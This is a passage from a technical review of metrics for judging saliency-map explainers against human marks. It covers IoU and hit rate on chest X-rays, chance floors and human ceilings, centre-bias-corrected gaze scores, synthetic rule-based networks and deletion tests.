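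Low agreement between experts limits what IoU can show. An explainer's IoU of 0.4 might be poor for an enlarged heart but as good as an expert's for a finding with blurred edges, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts do on the same finding. And when two explainers differ by less than two experts do, the higher score may only reflect a closer match to the drawing habits of the people who made the reference. Having several radiologists outline each finding would show how often the ranking of explainers changes depending on whose outlines are used.

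Hit rate is less sensitive to drawing habits, since a point well inside a lesion stays inside if the outline moves by a few pixels. The radiologists' hit rate was above 90 percent for four findings. But hit rate doesn't penalize serious omissions. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, a map that highlights only the left side gets full credit. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both metrics because, they argue, hit rate better reflects where a reader's diagnostic attention goes.

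### Choices behind the IoU

#### The threshold

Saporta and colleagues turned the heat maps into masks with Otsu's method, which splits the scores into a high group and a low group. As a check, they also tuned a threshold for each finding on 234 separate X-rays, trying values from 0.2 to 0.8 on the rescaled map. Grad-CAM again did better than the radiologists on two findings and worse on five, with no significant difference on the other three, so the comparison with radiologists does not seem to depend on the threshold rule.

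This check covers only Grad-CAM, so it does not show that the seven explainers would keep their order under another threshold. The brain-scan results of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest they might not.

#### Smoothing

Before computing IoU, Saporta and colleagues smoothed the maps of the three explainers that produce scattered points. They replaced each pixel's score with the average over a surrounding box. On DenseNet121, the box was 100 pixels wide for Integrated Gradients, 80 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 50 for DeepLIFT. They tuned these widths on the separate X-rays. They did not smooth the Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth.

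For hit rate they used the unsmoothed maps, reasoning that noise doesn't matter when the score depends on a single pixel. This is doubtful, because noise can easily change which pixel is highest. Suppose every pixel of a large lesion has a saliency of 5 and the background has a saliency of 1, except for one stray background pixel at 9. The unsmoothed map counts as a miss. After averaging over boxes of 3 by 3 pixels, the stray pixel falls to about 1.9 while the inside of the lesion stays at 5, so the smoothed map counts as a hit.

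For these three explainers, IoU and hit rate were therefore measured on different maps. If one of them ranks higher by IoU than by hit rate, the smoothing may be the reason. Grad-CAM's lead by IoU is more convincing because only its rivals' maps were smoothed. In *Saliency-Bench*, however, Grad-CAM had a lower IoU than Integrated Gradients.

#### Which X-rays count

The main IoU results cover only what Saporta and colleagues call true positives, X-rays with both a reference outline and a mask from the explainer. They did not want to penalise an explainer for the network's wrong diagnoses, especially since the radiologists knew which findings were present and the network had to detect them. In a second analysis, they included missed findings and false alarms, and erased the map whenever the network's probability for a finding was below a tuned limit. Grad-CAM was then significantly worse than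 the radiologists on seven of the ten findings, compared with five in the main results.

On this wider set of X-rays, IoU was higher when the network was more confident, for all ten findings, and they suggest that heat maps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive diagnosis. Erasing maps creates part of this relationship, because when the network gives a real finding a low probability, the map is blank and its IoU is 0 by definition. They computed hit rate only on X-rays where the finding was present, and it was positively related to confidence for just four findings.

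#### The size and shape of the finding

Grad-CAM's predicted IoU rises by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It falls by 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated examples, and by 0.26 as the outline fills less of the rectangle around it. Size and shape have similar effects on hit rate, so switching from IoU to hit rate does not remove them.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is responsible. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid they describe is about 143 pixels wide. If a mask covers exactly one cell and the cell contains a lesion of 70 by 70 pixels, the IoU is only 0.24, even though the mask is in the right place. Scores are also low for long, thin objects. The network recognised tubes and other devices very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU on them was 0.163 and its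 hit rate was 0.355.

### Five maps in three different orders

The later study by Wienholt and colleagues shows a much sharper conflict between hit rate and IoU on the same X-rays. MedicalPatchNet is a network that produces its own heat map as part of its diagnosis:

1. It cuts an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches.
2. It scores each patch for each finding without seeing the others.
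3. It averages the 64 patch scores and converts the result into a probability.

The patch scores are the heat map, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. To smooth it, Wienholt and colleagues shift the image several times and average the resulting maps. They also test a scaled version, with every patch score multiplied by the network's probability for the finding.

They compared these maps with three explainers applied to EfficientNetV2-S, an ordinary network of the type that MedicalPatchNet uses for its patches. The two networks diagnose about equally well, with mean areas under the ROC curve of 0.907 and 0.908. Averaged over the ten findings, the maps scored as follows:

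| Map | Hit rate | IoU, true positives only | IoU, including missed and false findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch scores, raw | 0.485 | 0.164 | 0.056 |
| Patch scores, scaled | 0.471 | 0.168 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.227 | 0.052 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.215 | 0.049 |

The patch maps have the highest hit rates and the lowest IoUs on true positives. The Spearman correlation between the rankings by hit rate and by IoU is −0.70. The hit rates of all five maps are far from the radiologists' mean of 0.814.

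A map that concentrates on the most informative patches can have its peak in the right place while covering little of the marked region. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of cardiomegaly. Radiologists outline the whole enlarged heart, while explainers typically highlight only the edges, which the network uses to determine the heart's size. Both are reasonable, but IoU penalizes the map for leaving out the middle of the heart.

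The raw patch map leads in hit rate mostly because of its results on lung lesions and pneumothorax (air around the lung), the two findings with the widest confidence intervals. Over the other eight findings, its mean hit rate is 0.44, barely above Grad-CAM's 0.42, while the scaled map reaches 0.49. The difference between the two patch maps is odd, because multiplying a whole map by one number cannot move its peak. It may come from the averaging over shifted images, which weights each shifted image by its own probability.

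#### Counting missed and false findings

When IoU includes missed findings and false alarms, the patch maps lead again. Each miss or false alarm scores 0, so this average is roughly the IoU on true positives multiplied by the share of counted cases that are true positives. Dividing the last column by the one before it puts that share at about 0.23 for all three explainers on the ordinary network, 0.34 for the raw patch map and 0.41 for the scaled one. These estimates are rough because the published averages run over ten findings. The patch maps' masks still overlap less with the outlines on true positives, so their lead seems to come from having fewer zeros.

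Scaling the map by the network's predicted probability probably removes some of the zeros. When the probability of a finding is low, scaling lowers every value in the map, so fewer healthy X-rays have any pixels above the threshold.

Wienholt and colleagues consider this version of IoU particularly relevant to clinics, because a highlighted region on a healthy lung can mislead a doctor. That is a good reason to report it for a complete system, but it is less useful for comparing explainers, because a false alarm scores 0 wherever the map points. In one of their examples, both networks wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and the raw patch map and all three explainers pointed to a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The maps revealed that the networks were relying on the tube, but they scored 0, the same as a map that highlighted a random rib.

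### Hit rates at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from one US hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and tested them there and at two other sites. On 520 findings from the CheXpert benchmark, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

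The radiologists' figure is higher than the 0.814 in the earlier comparison mainly because the two studies averaged differently. Wienholt and colleagues weighted ten findings equally. Chapagai and colleagues pooled all the cases across seven findings, so common findings on which radiologists agree, such as cardiomegaly, count for more.

They also computed hit rates on all the annotated findings at each site:

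| Site | Human marks | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the networks were trained | 191 boxes | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 827 outlines | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi, two hospitals | 1,243 boxed findings | 0.327 | 0.224 |

This table can't be used to rank hospitals, because a box is usually larger than an outline of the same finding and therefore easier to hit, and because the sites have different mixes of findings. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.964 for cardiomegaly at NIH but 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi.

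The choice of cases affects hit rate as much as it affects IoU. When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the Stanford findings that each network had detected, DenseNet-121's hit rate rose from 0.541 to 0.687, while the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151. The gap between the networks grew from 0.17 to 0.54. The transformer's low scores may be partly due to Grad-CAM, whose maps for that network agreed poorly with those of LIME and SHAP.

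#### Whether a well-placed map signals a correct diagnosis

Hospitals cannot compute hit rate or IoU in daily use because nobody has outlined the disease on a new patient's X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues tested a substitute that needs only the position of the chest, which software can find. Their measure, anatomical enrichment, is the share of the heat map's total score that falls on the chest, divided by the share of the image the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80 percent of the score, enrichment is 1.6.

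For DenseNet-121, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong positive diagnoses. The area under the ROC curve for separating the two by enrichment, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.484 at NIH, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. For the network's own confidence, it was 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector tuned at NIH made little difference at NIH and Stanford and made the detector worse in Hanoi.

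Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm, like a real finding, rests on strong evidence that usually lies in the chest. Enrichment is a much looser test than hit rate, because highlighting the wrong lung counts as much as highlighting the right one. The result therefore does not show whether a closer match with the diseased area would reveal errors. In Hanoi, 57 percent of DenseNet-121's positive diagnoses were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50 percent.

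## How much score a map earns without explaining anything

An IoU of 0.17 may mean that an explainer found part of the right region, or that it highlighted half the picture at random. An F1 of 0.50 may be mediocre, or as good as a second annotator's. To interpret a score, readers need a floor, which is what a map earns without any knowledge of the model, and a ceiling, which is what a person earns. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), a study of gaze prediction, puts both on one scale:

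rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The rescaled score has a general preference for the centre of the picture as its floor and a gold standard based on human gaze as its ceiling. Rescaling did not make the metrics agree on which gaze predictor was best, because it does not change the order of the scores within each metric. It only shows how large a difference between two scores is relative to the range from floor to ceiling.

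### What a random map scores

Suppose people marked a share *p* of a picture's *N* pixels, and a random mask covers a share *q*. On average, the two masks have pqN pixels in common, and their union holds (p + q − pq)N. The chance values follow from the definitions of the metrics:

| Score | Chance value | With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | p | 0.20 |
| Recall | q | 0.50 |
| IoU | pq / (p + q − pq) | 0.17 |
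| Dice | 2pq / (p + q) | 0.29 |
| AUPRC | about p | 0.20 |
| Hit rate | p | 0.20 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 |

The hate-speech posts of Talukdar and colleagues have similar values of *p* and *q*. Chance IoU there is about 0.16, and the median cut limits IoU to about 0.39. Their scores of 0.23 to 0.34 are therefore 30 to almost 80 percent of the way from chance to that limit, although the raw scores look low and close together.

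The formulas are less accurate for short texts. If people marked two of ten words and a map highlights one at random, the IoU is 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.10, while the formula gives 0.07. The gap is larger for average precision. With three of ten words marked, a random order averages 0.45 instead of the formula's 0.30, because a lucky hit near the top of the list raises precision a lot. Explainer A's score of 0.38 on the three marked words in the earlier ten-word example is therefore worse than chance.

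The chance value of IoU can also be written as 1 / (1/p + 1/q − 1), which rises with *q*. An uninformative map therefore scores highest when it highlights everything, which gives it an IoU of exactly *p*.

### Highlighting the whole skin lesion picture

Highlighting the whole picture would have scored well on large lesions in the skin-lesion experiment. Aksoy counts a lesion as large if it covers at least 84,880 pixels of a 768 by 768 mask, or 14.4 percent, so this strategy would give an IoU of at least 0.144 at every cut-off. AUC-IoU covers cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, so the area would be at least 0.144 × 0.9, or 0.13. Three methods scored lower on these lesions: plain Integrated Gradients (0.087), Blur (0.096) and Guided (0.121).

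The same calculation gives limits for the other sizes:

| Lesions | Share of the picture | AUC-IoU for highlighting everything | Explainers that must score lower | Explainers that must score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 6.9% | At most 0.06 | None | XRAI, Blur, SmoothGrad, Guided |
| Medium | 6.9% to 14.4% | 0.06 to 0.13 | Plain Integrated Gradients | XRAI, LIME |
| Large | At least 14.4% | At least 0.13 | Plain Integrated Gradients, Blur, Guided | None |

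The figure for large lesions is a minimum, because most of them are bigger than the smallest one in the group. If large lesions cover more than 16.6 percent of the image on average, a map that highlights the whole image also scores higher than SmoothGrad, which scored 0.149.

The floor changes how Aksoy's comparison of small and large lesions should be read. Blur scores the same on both, but that score is clearly above the floor for small lesions and clearly below it for large ones. Grad-CAM's score is 269 percent higher on large lesions, but the score for highlighting everything also at least doubles, so part of Grad-CAM's gain may come from target size alone.

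An explainer can locate the lesion correctly and still score below this floor. If a mask covers 2 percent of the picture and lies entirely inside a lesion covering 20 percent, its IoU is 0.10. That is half of what highlighting everything would earn, but a random mask of the same size would get only 0.02. The random mask is the right comparison for judging whether the explainer located the lesion. Highlighting everything tests the metric, and here AUC-IoU gives a useless map a higher score than a map that is correct but too small.

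### Looking where people always look

Random maps are easy to beat when people look at roughly the same part of every picture. *Bottom-up Attention, Models of* (2018) lists two tougher baselines for gaze prediction. One is a central blob stretched to the shape of the picture. The other is the gaze map from a different picture, which reflects viewers' habits but not the picture being scored.

The problem is worse for chest X-rays because they all have nearly the same layout. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues used 91 X-rays that five radiologists had each read in front of an eye-tracker. They compared each radiologist's gaze map with the average map of the other four, then did the same for Grad-CAM maps and for a simple outline of the lungs and the space between them. The outline contains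 no information about disease, but its Pearson correlation with the radiologists' gaze was 0.637, compared with 0.632 between radiologists.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore used two shuffled metrics, which discount the places where radiologists look on any X-ray. They lined up the X-rays by the position of the lungs and heart and averaged all the gaze maps. The shuffled correlation is

correlation with the gaze on this X-ray − correlation with the average gaze map

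The shuffled AUC compares a map's values at spots where radiologists looked with its values at spots drawn from the average gaze map, rather than from the whole image. A map that only reproduces where radiologists generally look therefore scores about 0.5.

| Map | Correlation | Correlation with average gaze | Shuffled correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
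| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 | 0.735 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

The correlations with average gaze are the differences between the other two columns. The paper's column headings label the ordinary scores as shuffled, but its text makes clear that they are not. The network without attention gates, which are layers that learn to emphasise parts of the image, has the higher ordinary scores, and the network with them has the higher shuffled ones. Correcting for average gaze therefore changes which map ranks first. Of the two gaps in shuffled scores, only the one in correlation is too large to be noise.

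Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, once centre bias is taken into account, explanation maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. The shuffled correlations of 0.029 and 0.028 support this only weakly, because random noise would score 0 and the human score is barely higher, which leaves almost no range for comparing maps. The two similar differences also come from very different maps, since Grad-CAM's correlation with the actual gaze is only about half the radiologist's. On shuffled AUC, Grad-CAM gets halfway from 0.5 to the human score.

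Subtraction can also penalise a map too heavily. The lung outline scores well below random noise on shuffled correlation, although it predicts gaze far better than noise does. A map that correctly points to a lesion earns little credit if the lesion lies where radiologists usually look.

The best Grad-CAM maps in the study were averages over all 14 of the network's labels, including conditions it had not detected. Averaging probably helped because radiologists check for every abnormality, but the resulting map no longer explains any particular diagnosis. The radiologists agreed with each other more on abnormal X-rays. Their shuffled correlation was 0.048 on the 74 abnormal X-rays and −0.056 on the 17 normal ones, where each radiologist's gaze was closer to the general viewing pattern than to colleagues' gaze on the same image.

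### Maps that never consult the model

Researchers can also require an explainer to beat the best of several trivial maps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Its trivial maps, which don't use the detector, are random noise, a blob in the centre and the image's edges. An explainer passes only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its advantage over the strongest trivial map lies entirely above zero.

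They scored the maps on 200 photographs with local AI edits. They compared each map with the region the editing tool was told to change. That region is not a human annotation, but the scoring problem is the same.

| Map | Average precision | Relevance mass | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edges | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Region ensemble (their own method) | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
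| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.205 |

The noise map's average precision and relevance mass suggest that the edits cover about 17 percent of a picture. The centre blob matches the region ensemble's 0.466, well above that floor, without using any information from the photograph or the detector. On hit rate, the edge map beats every explainer that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs. Relevance mass is the only metric on which some explainers beat all three trivial maps.

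Much of the centre blob's success comes from large edits, which almost always cover the middle of the frame. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the ensemble had an average precision of 0.336, compared with 0.290 for the blob. On the eight with the largest edits, the blob scored higher, at 0.925 to the ensemble's 0.743.

Kuturin and colleagues also blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the detector's score fell. Twelve of the 17 other maps beat random noise on this test, but the centre and edge maps did not. Occlusion beat noise easily, despite its low average precision. No map beat noise on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. Comparison with a trivial map can therefore also show that a model has barely responded to what researchers want explained.

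The shape of a trivial map affects how well it scores. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), by Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, compared seven explainers with human gaze maps on 50 pictures. It also scored a small centred blob, made by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid with a 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The blob's mean Pearson correlation with gaze was 0.35, higher than that of five of the seven explainers, including Grad-CAM (0.28) and Integrated Gradients (0.19). With only 50 pictures, the lead over Grad-CAM could be due to chance.

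The same blob scored below all seven explainers on similarity, which measures the area two maps share. In the experiment by Bylinskii and colleagues, however, a centre blob scored higher on similarity than another person's gaze map. The difference probably comes from width, since a narrow blob is zero over most of the picture and doesn't overlap with gaze there. Evaluators who want a demanding baseline should therefore tune the blob's width to the metric.

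Trivial maps can also score well on tests of faithfulness. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner. It got the best possible result on Average Drop, which multiplies the picture by the map and measures how much confidence the network loses. Fake-CAM leaves nearly the whole picture visible, so the network loses almost no confidence.

One remedy, called ADCC, combines Average Drop with a penalty for highlighting too much and a check that the map stays the same when recomputed on the masked picture. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested it with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. This map only dims the picture, which the networks could evidently still recognise, and it incurs only half the penalty for size. On 1,000 pictures and four networks,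 it scored about as well as real explainers on both Average Drop and ADCC. It scored poorly on ROAD, which removes pixels in order of importance, because a nearly constant map has no useful order.

Metrics that compare maps with human marks would disagree in a similar way. At cut-offs up to 0.5, the grey map highlights almost everything and gets an IoU of about *p*, while its Spearman correlation with any human ranking is close to 0. Trivial maps can therefore be used to test metrics as well as explainers. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) used noise, edges and a centred blob to test 14 metrics, checking whether each metric ranked the three maps where they belonged.

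### How well people agree with one another

Explainers can hardly be expected to match one person's marks perfectly when other people do not. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of passages in news stories that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators reached an F1 of only 0.50 against each other. The best language model reached 0.22 when asked to find the passages. That is a poor result on a scale that ends at 1, and still a poor one on a scale that ends at 0.50, but the model is 44 percent of the way there instead of 22. (The models marked passages directly, without saliency maps.)

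Skin lesions have clearer boundaries, but people still disagree about them. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) collected 2,394 images in which at least two annotators had outlined the lesion. The mean IoU between two outlines was 0.68 and the mean Dice 0.78. On 23 images, annotators outlined areas that did not overlap at all. Even when two standard methods merged the same outlines into a single mask, the mean Dice between the resulting masks was only 0.86.

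Aksoy's images have only one outline each, so a ceiling can't be calculated from them, but these figures give a rough one. A second annotator's outline would have the same IoU at every cut-off, so its AUC-IoU would be about 0.68 × 0.9, or 0.61. On large lesions, highlighting everything scores at least 0.13, so XRAI's leading score of 0.254 is at most about a quarter of the way from that floor to this ceiling. Abhishek and colleagues cite evidence that annotators agree less on malignant lesions, and a third of Aksoy's images show melanomas, so the true ceiling may be lower.

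#### Smoothing

For gaze maps, the ceiling depends on how much researchers blur the fixations. Bylinskii and colleagues used a blur of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their data, which roughly matches the area of sharp vision and allows for eye-tracker error. Suppose two people each look at one spot on a large picture. If the spots are *d* pixels apart and the blur has width σ, the correlation between the two maps is about exp(−d²/4σ²). For spots 70 pixels apart, widening the blur from 35 to 70 pixels raises the correlation from 0.37 to 0.78, even though the fixations are the same.

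Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, used webcams to record where people looked while answering questions about pictures. They blurred the gaze points by 3 percent of the picture's diagonal to allow for webcam noise, then measured how much of the picture had map values in the upper half of their range. Because the result depends on the blur and the threshold, they compare it only among maps of the same type. A human ceiling likewise applies only to explainers scored against human maps with the same blur.

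#### The number of people

The ceiling also rises with the number of people behind the human standard. If each person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two people's maps have a correlation of *r*, one person's correlation with the average of *k* others is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.50 for one other person, 0.63 for four and 0.71 for a very large group. An explainer's correlation grows by the same factor, so its ratio to the human score stays the same as long as both are scored against averages of the same number of people. Scoring the explainer against a group average but people against each other in pairs would overstate how well the explainer does relative to people.

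Some measures of agreement are too high when very few people respond. The main part of HumanVQA covers 960 questions with two possible answers, and Kang and colleagues measure agreement as the share of people who gave the most common answer. With one person, the figure is always 100 percent. Six people answering by coin toss would average 66 percent. When Kang and colleagues split their data into groups of one to four responses, the median agreement reached 100 percent, which they attribute to the small numbers. Without the split, groups had four to nine online responses and the medians ranged from 75 to 86 percent.

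Much of that range comes from how people saw the pictures. When they saw them for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, one person's chance-corrected agreement with the majority of the others was 0.37. When they read the question first and had unlimited time, it was 0.63. These figures measure agreement on answers, not on marked regions, but they show how much a human reference point can change while the material stays the same. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 answered more accurately than people who had only glimpsed the pictures, and six did better than people who had read the question first and had unlimited time.

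## Whether any of these scores identifies the better explanation

Floors and ceilings make a score easier to interpret, but they don't show that the metric gives better maps higher scores. When Spearman correlation favours one explainer and IoU favours another, choosing which metric to trust requires separate evidence about the explainers. Researchers have looked for such evidence in people's opinions of the maps, in networks trained to follow a known rule, and in how a network's output changes when they remove the highlighted features.

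### What people think of the maps

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten online workers to outline the areas of each picture that best explained its label. They added the outlines together, so each pixel's value reflected how many workers had chosen it, and trimmed the result to the edge of the object. Like the ClickMe maps, the combined maps give more weight to an animal's face than to the rest of its body.

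They then made Grad-CAM maps for 100 pictures of cats and dogs and had 200 people rate maps from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the maps' scores against the pooled marks and at 0.27 with their scores against object masks. Because the two sets of scores correlate at 0.90 with each other, a gap of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance with 100 pictures. However, the published p-value is smaller for the weaker correlation, which cannot happen if both come from the same pictures. Even the scores against the pooled marks account for only 18 percent of the variation in ratings.

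Mohseni and colleagues compared two kinds of human ground truth but used the same metric throughout, so their study leaves the choice between ranking and overlap open. The metric was mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the map's value and the human value over all pixels. It needs no cut-off, but it can give a blank map a better score than an informative one. If an object fills 10 percent of a picture, a blank map has an error of 0.10 against the object mask. A map with values of 1 on the object and 0.2 everywhere else has an error of 0.18, although it shows exactly where the object is. Scoring the same maps with Spearman correlation, IoU and average precision would show which metric best predicts the ratings.

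Raters also seemed to mind missed parts of an animal more than highlighted background. If so, a metric meant to predict ratings should weight recall above precision. Two regression lines relating error to rating had slopes of −0.31 for missed regions and −0.12 for background. But these slopes also depend on how much each kind of error varies between pictures, so the steeper one does not prove that raters cared more. Raters were also lenient about some large omissions. Nobody rated any map below 3, even when it highlighted only one of several animals and scored below 0.3 against both standards.

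A more basic limitation of ratings is that people judge a map by what they expect to see. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that users may call a map bad when it correctly shows that a network relies on a shortcut. Ratings therefore also measure plausibility, and their agreement with human annotations can't show that either identifies a faithful explanation.

Overlap and pointing scores were poor predictors of which maps helped people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). In the main study, 320 participants saw a picture with a classifier's label and confidence, in most cases alongside a visual explanation, and decided whether the label was correct. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with the map's IoU and 0.21 with whether its peak fell on the object. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07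 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second explainer on both kinds of picture.

This test has limits too. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so "yes" was always the right answer and the correlations don't measure whether a map helps viewers notice the classifier's mistakes. Some maps had only two viewers, which makes the accuracy for a single picture very noisy and pulls the correlations towards zero.

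### Networks that follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, avoid human expectations by controlling what the network learns. Their pictures are 64 pixels wide and black, with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present, and otherwise 0".
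2. Generate and label pictures with every combination of objects that the rule covers.
3. Train a network until it answers almost perfectly on new pictures.
4. Compare pictures that differ in one object to check that the network follows the rule.
5. Test whether each explainer highlights the objects that the rule uses.

Two of the seven rules depend on a single object. The other five are more complex, and four of them are conditional. In one of these four, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

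Kim and colleagues mainly used relevance mass, the share of a map's total score that falls on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a pass. Most explainers passed on average on the simple rules, but the exceptions included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. Every explainer did worse on the complex rules. Only one, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, passed for every tested combination of objects under a complex rule, and it did so for just one of the five complex rules. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer could not have worked out the rule from its maps. Scores fell further when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

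Object size partly explains some of the failures. Under two of the rules, the small box can determine the answer while an irrelevant letter is in the picture. The box has only 16 pixels, so its pixels need much higher scores than the letter's for the box to hold more than half of the total score.

#### The case against matching the mask size

Kim and colleagues also computed IoU, highlighting as many pixels as the relevant objects contained. They object that this hides relevance on objects the network ignores. In their example, the relevant object has 247 pixels with a value of 1, an irrelevant object has pixels with a value of 0.8, and the background is close to 0. The irrelevant object holds 24 percent of the map's total, but none of its pixels make it into the mask. Their totals imply that it has about 100 pixels, which gives these scores for the same map:

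| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| IoU, mask matched in size | 1 |
| Average precision | 1 |
| IoU, cut-off at half the maximum | 0.71 |
| Relevance mass | 0.75 |

The example is an equally strong objection to average precision and every other score that uses only the order of the pixels. The problem also arose in practice. As the number of objects in the pictures increased, relevance mass on the correct ones fell, while IoU hardly changed.

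This is good evidence that size-matched IoU misses a real fault, but it doesn't show that relevance mass is the correct metric, because relevance mass still changes when every score is squared. Both metrics also supported the same main conclusion, that explainers do well on simple rules and poorly on complex ones.

#### How certain the known answer is

A rule does not always determine which pixels a map should highlight. When a network answers 0 because a box is missing, for example, there are no pixels to mark. A trained network may also fail to follow the reasoning that its data were designed to teach. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns of this problem and pairs artificial data with networks whose weights are set by hand. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks for tabular data that define the correct explanation without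 reference to the model. The single-object comparisons of Kim and colleagues address much of this concern, though they can't show which part of a letter the network uses.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested metrics directly, using images in which the relevant region was known. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on busy illustrations from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help the network tell the classes apart. They made saliency maps with ten explainers on four networks and measured each map's cosine similarity to the shape's mask. They checked which faithfulness metrics, none of which use the mask, best predicted this similarity.

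ARCC, the researchers' own metric, performed best. It combines the order-based ROAD test with two measures that depend on the map's values. The comparison used cosine similarity, which also depends on those values, so it may favour ARCC. On a second dataset, where the standard came from removing parts of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Even when researchers know the right answer, they have to choose how to measure a map's distance from it, and that choice can affect which metric performs best.

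### What happens when the highlighted features disappear

Deletion tests need neither human marks nor a known rule. Oliva and Lago-Fernández, in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, turn them into a single score. For each percentage *k*, they measure the network's accuracy after removing the *k* percent of features with the lowest relevance (A), and again after removing all the other features instead (B). The coefficient, or EPC, is

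EPC(k) = (k/100) × (A − B) / accuracy on the full input

Suppose a network with 95 percent accuracy is still 90 percent accurate when it sees only the top tenth of the pixels, but only 10 percent accurate when it sees the other nine tenths. At *k* = 90, the EPC is 0.9 × (0.90 − 0.10)/0.95, or about 0.76. The overall score is the area under the EPC curve divided by the area under its expected ceiling, *k*/100. A perfect explainer would normally score 1.

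Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested five explainers on 100 photographs with the MobileNet network. They removed pixels by setting them to a constant value or by blurring them, and also checked how many of the top 1 percent of pixels lay inside a box people had drawn around the object.

| Explainer | EPC, constant value | EPC, blur | Top 1% inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
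| One-step Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Grad-CAM drops from first place to last when pixels are blurred instead of replaced with a constant value. Oliva and Lago-Fernández attribute its lead to the constant value. Replacing thousands of scattered pixels with it creates artificial edges that disrupt the network, while replacing Grad-CAM's compact patches creates few.

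Blur is not neutral either. With the standard settings of the software they used, it is only about 2.6 pixels wide, so large shapes and colours remain visible after "removal". One-step Integrated Gradients is identical to gradient times input when its baseline is zero. These two explainers tie with the constant value but differ under blur, which suggests that both versions of Integrated Gradients used the blurred picture as their baseline in the blur test. If so, they measured the same change that the test then made.

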